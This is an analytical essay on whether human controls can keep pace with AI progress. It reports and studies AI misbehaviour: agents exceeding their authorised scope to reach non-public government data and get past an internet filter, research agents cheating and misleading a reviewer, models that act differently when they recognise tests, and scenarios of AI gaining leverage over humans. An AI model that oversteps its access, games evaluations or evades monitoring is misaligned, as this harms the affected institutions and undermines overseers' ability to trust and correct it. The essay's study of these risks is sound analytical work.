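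OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this works, OpenAI will decide whether to pause such activity within about an hour of detecting it, but the target does not cover behaviour that the system misses. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

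### The Medicare portal

The second case shows how a response can be delayed when one organisation depends on another for a warning. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*, OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September.

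The 84-day delay was 54 days to notice and 30 days to send an email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. After a weekend, they confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

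OpenAI took so long to notice partly because it was looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The 30 days are harder to excuse, since the agency couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that OpenAI's published framework for reporting such incidents puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". The company does intend to publish a first notice as soon as possible. It can reasonably delay a public notice until the flaw is repaired, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the affected agency.

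OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had already disclosed another case more quickly. On 29 September it learned that an agent had accessed non-public fire statistics held by the New South Wales parks service, and it told the national cyber agency two days later, after an internal review. OpenAI had become much faster at deciding to tell people, but the access had probably taken place in June, so the company had still taken three to four months to notice it.

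| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Putting the defence in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | before April 2021 | 39 months | 24 months for general-purpose models, 40 for the first high-risk uses |
| Hugging Face attack | 9 days from the start of the peak | almost immediate, once OpenAI knew | 39 days until the largest training run restarted |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days to tell the government | 5 days for the agency to confirm the flaw, with repairs under way |
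| New South Wales parks service | 3 to 4 months | 2 days to tell the government | not known |

The EU took years to decide and implement, whereas OpenAI was mostly slow to notice. More money for monitoring might shorten OpenAI's delay, but it wouldn't shorten the EU's. All three incidents come from one company that has disclosed a good deal about them, and the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, so typical noticing times may be longer.

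### How long society has to prepare

Developers can fix their own systems, but other people also need to prepare for what AI makes possible. Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that AI policy has concentrated on which systems companies build and who can get them. They want more attention to adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They divide the possible measures into three kinds, which fraud with cloned voices can illustrate:

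- Avoid the harmful use, for example by prosecuting fraudsters.
- Defend against it, for example by having banks call customers back on a known number.
- Remedy the damage, for example by refunding victims.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to assess risks, choose responses, carry them out, and repeat the cycle as AI changes. This cycle closely resembles the three parts of response time, but it has no deadline.

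In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) observes that the first AI system with a given capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Trying to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands forever would therefore require ever more intrusive surveillance. Toner proposes building defences during what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

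During the buffer, people have a fairly clear idea of what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. Governments could, for example, help power companies rework their cyber security, or expand screening of synthetic DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of freely available models, and better tests can lengthen it by revealing earlier that a capability is coming.

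Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. That gap is much shorter than Toner's couple of years, partly because the two figures have different end points. A newly released open model may still need expensive hardware, so a well-funded criminal group could use it long before someone with a laptop could. Epoch's figure is also an average for general capability, so a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower.

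A four-month buffer would have been long enough for OpenAI's 39-day response. The EU's amending law took eight months, twice as long as the buffer, and enforcement powers over general-purpose models came 44 months after ChatGPT. Forecasting could lengthen the buffer. If tests gave clear warning eight months before a capability first appeared, the buffer would be 12 months, and a law that took eight months to pass would leave four months to carry it out. But lawmakers would have to act on a forecast, and they have often found it hard to act even on dangers that already exist.

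Toner warns that the buffer may be too short. If someone discovered a technique that suddenly made widely used models much better at hacking, there would be no buffer at all. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have long experience of people misusing dangerous tools, but none of machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. The incidents of 2026 support that distinction. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face and an unreleased model accessed the Medicare portal, so in both cases the harm came before the capability had begun to spread.

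### Whether AI's effects spread slowly enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption behind all these comparisons, that institutions have to keep pace with AI's growing capability. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slower process of people adopting those products and organisations rearranging their work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations test new tools carefully. If they are right, institutions have years or decades to respond to most of AI's effects, however fast the models improve.

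Business surveys give them some support. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI after another 56 months. Over the same eight months, AI's time horizon would have doubled twice at the four-month rate. Adoption often speeds up once a technology becomes familiar, so firms may reach the halfway mark sooner than this straight-line projection suggests. The survey also counts a firm that uses a chatbot for emails the same as one that has handed its accounts over to AI. Even so, adoption has grown far more slowly than AI's performance on benchmarks.

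Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs, because workers and schools would have time to adjust. It is less reassuring about AI systems that can act on the outside world by themselves, because their developer may be the only adopter they need. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, all run by a single company, and no other firm had to adopt anything. The Medicare incident needed only one agent and a public website.

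Only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on slow adoption. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish their argument about slow effects on the labour market from their argument about resilience to misuse. Resilience spreads defences across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint, as restricting access to AI does. They think policymakers can invest heavily in resilience now or face pressure later for more burdensome and less effective measures. The 2026 incidents are compatible with this view, and better defences might have kept the agent out of the website.

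Defences also have to spread by adoption. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI for its paperwork may also take five years to replace vulnerable software, and attackers don't have to wait for it. Slow adoption therefore gives people more time only when the harm comes from adoption itself. When one company or criminal group can cause the harm alone, slow adoption mostly delays the defence. Some defences avoid this delay because a few suppliers can install them for everyone, as when the maker of an operating system sends out an automatic update.

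### Using AI to respond faster

AI can also shorten response times. OpenAI's new monitoring already uses AI to look for problems in more text than any human team could read. Simple detectors check every piece of text a model generates, and more powerful automated investigators examine whatever looks suspicious.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could also work out the defence. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The researchers chose ten ways in which it can fail, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each one, they set five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model:

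1. The agents read a survey of earlier research, and each proposes a training method.
2. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks.
4. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

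The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents try to increase the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

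On all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

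The contest favoured the agents, which could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the agents' lead is luck, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

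In another test, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this result holds more widely, a weaker AI could do much of the known safety work on its successor in days. However, the audit covered only those ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

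The agents help people find fixes faster for problems they can already measure. In the Medicare case, the agency confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email, so an instant fix would have saved little time compared with the 84 days that came before. Agents also can't work on a failure until someone has noticed it and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

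The researchers also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system might tamper with the scoring itself.

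*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how alignment research done by AI agents could go wrong even if the agents don't sabotage it. Much of this research consists of tasks with no clear test of success, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that the next system is safe. Agents may make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. People would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures with good benchmarks to avoid this problem, so we can infer little from their results about how often it would occur elsewhere.

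Response time is also easy to underestimate when errors go undetected. Suppose agents produce a fix in six hours, it passes every test, and the developer installs it the same day. If the fix doesn't work on the next model and nobody finds out for a year, the real response time is more than a year, and for most of that time nobody will have been looking for a better fix.

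## Whether a gradual gap lets controls keep up

According to the argument from developing controls, people can strengthen their controls on AI as it improves, because it improves in steps. "Gradual" can describe the size of the steps or the time between them, and controls depend on both.

### Small steps and long intervals

Suppose AI is going to improve by a fixed amount, enough to take it from its present level to far beyond any human. This could happen in at least three ways:

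- The quick staircase: ten equal steps over three years
- The slow staircase: ten equal steps over three centuries
- The late jump: no change for three centuries, then the whole gain at once

On the quick staircase, people see nine intermediate systems before the final one, but have less than four months to learn from each. A company that needs two months to upgrade its monitoring software can finish before the next system appears, but a law that takes eight months, as the EU's recent amendment did, arrives two steps late. On the slow staircase, people have 30 years between steps, which is enough to pass laws, negotiate treaties and train inspectors.

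The late jump gives people as much time to prepare as the slow staircase, but no earlier machines to learn from. People told in 1726 that thinking machines would arrive in 2026 could have spent 300 years planning, but they would have had no machine to test their plans on. Similarly, large mammals lived in the Americas for millions of years before humans arrived, without learning anything about human hunters.

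If a control takes two years to put in place, the quick staircase allows one and a half rounds of response in total and the late jump allows 150. But a round is much less useful if nobody can find out whether the last defence worked, and the count leaves this out. Steps give people information, and long intervals give them time to use it. OpenAI's case for gradual release is mostly about the information. Whether people also get the time depends on how fast the steps come.

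### Davidson's model of a fast, continuous takeoff

The argument's first premise is that the gap opens in steps. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, was an early attempt to calculate how long those steps might take in total. He asked how much time would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means automating the task would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year.

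Davidson treats this as a journey:

takeoff time ≈ distance / average speed

He measures the distance in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run at any time:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that a system able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If human investment alone drove progress, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and going from 20% of the tasks to all of them would take about eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment gives 12 years. Letting AI help with the research reduces this to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with randomly chosen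 assumptions, the median was about three years, and 80% of the runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal range, which allows for things the model leaves out, was 0.3 to 20 years.

The speed comes partly from AI's help with research, which also brings the later steps closer together. Scott Alexander explains in his blog Astral Codex Ten that Davidson borrowed a standard economic model in which tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest. A number called ρ (rho) sets how severe these bottlenecks are, and Davidson used −0.5. In the simplest version of such a model, suppose AI does an unlimited amount of work on a share *a* of the research tasks, while people do as much as before on the others. Then:

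speedup = (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ) = 1 / (1 − *a*)²

Automating half of the tasks makes research at most four times faster. Automating 90% makes it up to 100 times faster, and 95% up to 400 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few, and people used to the early pace would be badly prepared for the later one.

Progress without jumps can still be fast. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates that even without jumps, takeoff has about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and a 60% chance of lasting less than five.

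The model assumes that progress will be continuous, so it can't be evidence for that. It leaves out the possibility of a new approach that works much better than today's and makes the old calculations about computing power irrelevant, which MIRI's researchers have long expected. The best evidence for the assumption is that METR's time horizon has risen from minutes to about a working week without an obvious jump. This makes the assumption more likely, but we would see the same record before a sudden jump.

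A longer takeoff gives people more practice with weaker systems, but it can also make the final system arrive sooner. If the difficulty of building the final system is fixed, a longer takeoff means that useful but weaker AI appears earlier and starts speeding up research. In Davidson's model, making the takeoff two years longer brings the final system forward by about three years.

Forecasts have mostly shifted towards faster AI progress since 2023. Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043. In the model, investors recognised AI's importance around 2034, a date Alexander already thought far too late. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system, although its definition differs from Davidson's. Christiano originally gave a 30% chance that world output would double in one year before it had doubled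 in four. He later raised this to 40 or 50%, but gave a truly sudden change less than a 10% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median is 2050, are the main exception.

In a later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and others forecast what happens after AI takes over AI research completely. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would then pack more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would pack in more than ten. In a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Together, these forecasts support the premise that the gap opens in steps, but they make it harder to defend the premise that controls can be upgraded in time.

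### Whether one system teaches people about the next

Christiano and Pope give different reasons for thinking that people can learn from each system how to control the next. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of a powerful AI to come first and to have almost as much impact. If he is right, the earlier version should also cause many of the same problems while its developers can still correct them.

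Pope's reason is that developers can experiment. His two routes to a fast takeoff are AI that helps with AI research and AI that gathers its own training data. Weak forms of both already exist, so researchers can test safety methods on them now. He also listed eight methods for making AI behave as intended and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the 88 pairings to conflict catastrophically. For example, developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Pope expected this to work just as well after researchers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

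Pope accepted that there would be some interference, and his expectation has held up reasonably well for the kind of advances he listed. But those advances mostly made training cheaper or more effective. None gave a system a new way to make a failing safety method look successful.

Recognising a test could do that. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They looked for covert actions, such as a model deliberately withholding or distorting information its user needs. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

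This control appears to work, but Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test made them act covertly less often.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.5% of tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 99% of tests, they will see it misbehave in only 0.1%. The new model will look five times safer, although it has only become better at spotting tests.

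Developers can reply that they also watch how systems behave in ordinary use, as OpenAI did with its model for long-running tasks. They can also build tests from real tasks, which are harder to recognise as tests. These methods work well for failures that do limited damage, since staff can see the failure, pause access and write a new test. They help much less against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough for misbehaviour to succeed, because its first failure might be one that people can't correct.

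So far, people have learned a good deal about each generation of AI systems from the one before it. Those lessons are least likely to carry over when they matter most, which is when a system first becomes able to choose what its testers see.

### Losing influence without an alarm

The third premise, that people can upgrade controls before the next step, assumes that something prompts them to. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI knew that it needed better monitoring. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control without such an event. People and institutions hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. This could happen without any AI seizing power or any single dramatic advance.

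Economies and governments serve people partly because of votes, strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, a government could neglect its citizens and still function. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

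People might not notice the change, because for a long time it could feel like prosperity. If human income fell from 60% of the economy to 6% while AI made the economy 20 times larger, people would be twice as rich as before but have a tenth of their former share. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. A simple model in their paper suggests that even wages may be a poor warning, since they rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

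Using one institution to repair another can make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on the government instead of employers, even though the government no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend some of their new wealth on influencing politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could measure how many major business decisions AI makes, require human approval for important ones, or tax AI revenue more heavily. But the more money a rule costs companies, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries that forgo the benefits of AI may fall behind others. The researchers therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but they believe that people can intervene now.

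*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a similar idea in the form of a bargain. Write *d* for how much the AI depends on humans, *c* for what a conflict would cost it, and *h* for the share of resources that humans need. Human leverage is enough only while:

*d* + *c* > *h*

For example, if humans need 20% and the AI would lose 10% in a conflict, humans are safe until the AI's dependence on them falls to 10%. Dependence can drop from 90% to 11% without changing the outcome, but a further drop to 10% ends that safety. Laws would then protect people only if they still bound the AI after humans had lost their leverage.

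### Whether people would notice and resist

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he points out that one person would have almost no bargaining power if society united against them, but societies very rarely do. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against humans, and thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely.

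Cowen's point about collusion would be a strong reply to a story about an AI conspiracy, but it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that many companies and officials separately follow their own incentives. Workers can lose their jobs to machines without the machines colluding. His other point, that cheap AI may leave ownership spread among many people, is more relevant, because the AI's owners would still receive its income.

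Davidson develops that objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will own shares and land, AI can invest on their behalf, and governments can tax whatever income AI systems keep. He therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose their own power if their AI systems were honest with them, since there would be few enough of them to coordinate. He guesses that scenarios in which researchers solve alignment but all humans still lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

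Formal power can outlast real power, though. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, shares keep their value only while the state is willing to enforce shareholders' rights. But the monarchy is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, since Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and James II lost his throne in 1688.

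Davidson also thinks people can leave much of this problem until later, because a slow loss of influence would give them time to understand it, with help from AI advisers. An attempt by AI to seize power, by contrast, might be obvious only when it was too late. If everyone were losing out, they would all have a strong reason to act. This argument from developing controls depends on people recognising the loss while they can still reverse it. It is weakest if people grow richer as their share shrinks, because most of them would have no complaint.

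In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

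Events in 2026 partly support him. For example, Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach within a month of the company reporting it. But that inquiry followed an incident with a date and a company to blame, and a slow loss of influence would have neither. Opposition may also fade without producing lasting controls.

It also matters what people are trying to keep control of. The framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from the things humans care about, and allows that they might keep control of these without directly controlling AI. A patient, for example, decides whether to have an operation without directing the surgeon's hands. Davidson similarly argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is trustworthy. On this view, a large number of handovers is not alarming in itself. People would need to watch whether they can still refuse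 what an AI proposes to do, and whether refusing still makes a difference.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Controls can also get weaker between one step and the next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing powerful models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

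This casts some doubt on the premise that people upgrade controls in time. A pledge to pause is most useful when models are advancing quickly and safeguards are behind, but that is also when rivals are most likely to be close. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a company that paused alone for four months would resume with its rivals' models able to handle tasks twice as long as before.

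Anthropic's change is defensible because if one careful company stops while the others carry on, dangerous systems may arrive almost as soon, and the careful company will have less influence over them. The pledge may also have been weaker than it looked, since Anthropic wrote it and could rewrite it. Both points suggest that a control that depends on one company's restraint will probably fail under competition, even if the company is sincere. A rule that bound all the leading companies would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, but it would take far longer to agree on.

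### Whether humans can set the pace

The clearest difference between the two gaps is that humans control the pace of AI development. Apes didn't design humans and couldn't delay improvements in human tools. AI companies decide when to start a training run, how much computing power to give it and whether to release the result. They can also stop a run halfway through, as they did several times in 2026.

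OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack lasted between two weeks and a little over a month, and another began in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had said in August that it was halting outside cyber security evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

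The companies lost time and money by pausing, so the pauses are evidence that developers can slow down. But the pauses were short, and each followed a failure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. If a company releases a major new model every six months and adds a three-week pause each time, the interval between models grows by only about 12%. If an important control takes two years to upgrade, the six-month interval would have to quadruple for the control to keep up with each new model.

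Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more than this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. But the pledge Anthropic and OpenAI shared was about evaluators, who can tell a company that it is going too fast but can't slow down its competitors.

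Others who influence the pace disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied there is no need for the whole industry to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's decision to delay its own launch, which suggests he objects more to a collective slowdown than to caution. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to stifle AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

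Whether humans can set the pace therefore depends on which humans we mean. Each company can stop its own training, and the American government could probably slow every company in the country. Humanity as a whole could set a common pace only through an agreement between competing companies and governments. In 2026, they agreed on auditors and evaluators much more readily than on speed.

Pacing could also become harder as AI does more of the research. A company can always turn off its computers, but it gives up more by stopping for a month if AI would have made a year's progress in that time. The incentive to continue would then be greatest when progress is fastest, which is also when people would most need extra time.

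### Why a slow gap didn't help the apes

History seems to offer a direct objection to the argument that a gradual gap lets controls keep up. Humans pulled ahead of other species very slowly by the standards of AI, with many intermediate stages, and apes still ended up with no control over humans. African elephants adapted well enough to survive for a long time, but they gained no say in what people did next. If small steps and plenty of time were enough, these animals should have gained some control.

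The usual reply is that apes could neither see the gap coming nor coordinate. They didn't track how stone tools changed from century to century, so they couldn't project the trend. A troop that understood the danger couldn't have warned other troops or agreed with them on a response. In the staircase comparison, apes had long intervals between steps but learned almost nothing from the steps. Humans publish measurements of AI's progress every few months. They can also negotiate about it, as the United States and China did in September 2026 when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

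This answers the comparison with apes well, but it doesn't show that foresight and coordination are enough. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a human example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they still missed out on most of the new wealth.

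English landowners could also coordinate, because they dominated Parliament. In 1815 they used it to pass the Corn Laws, which protected their income by keeping out foreign grain, but Parliament repealed the laws in 1846. Many landowners had also made money from coal mines and railways on their estates, so they each had a reason to welcome changes that weakened landowners as a group. They remained comfortable for generations afterwards, partly because the people who overtook them were other humans living under the same laws. AI companies have a similar problem, because each one gains from releasing its next model soon, even if all of them would be safer with longer intervals between models.
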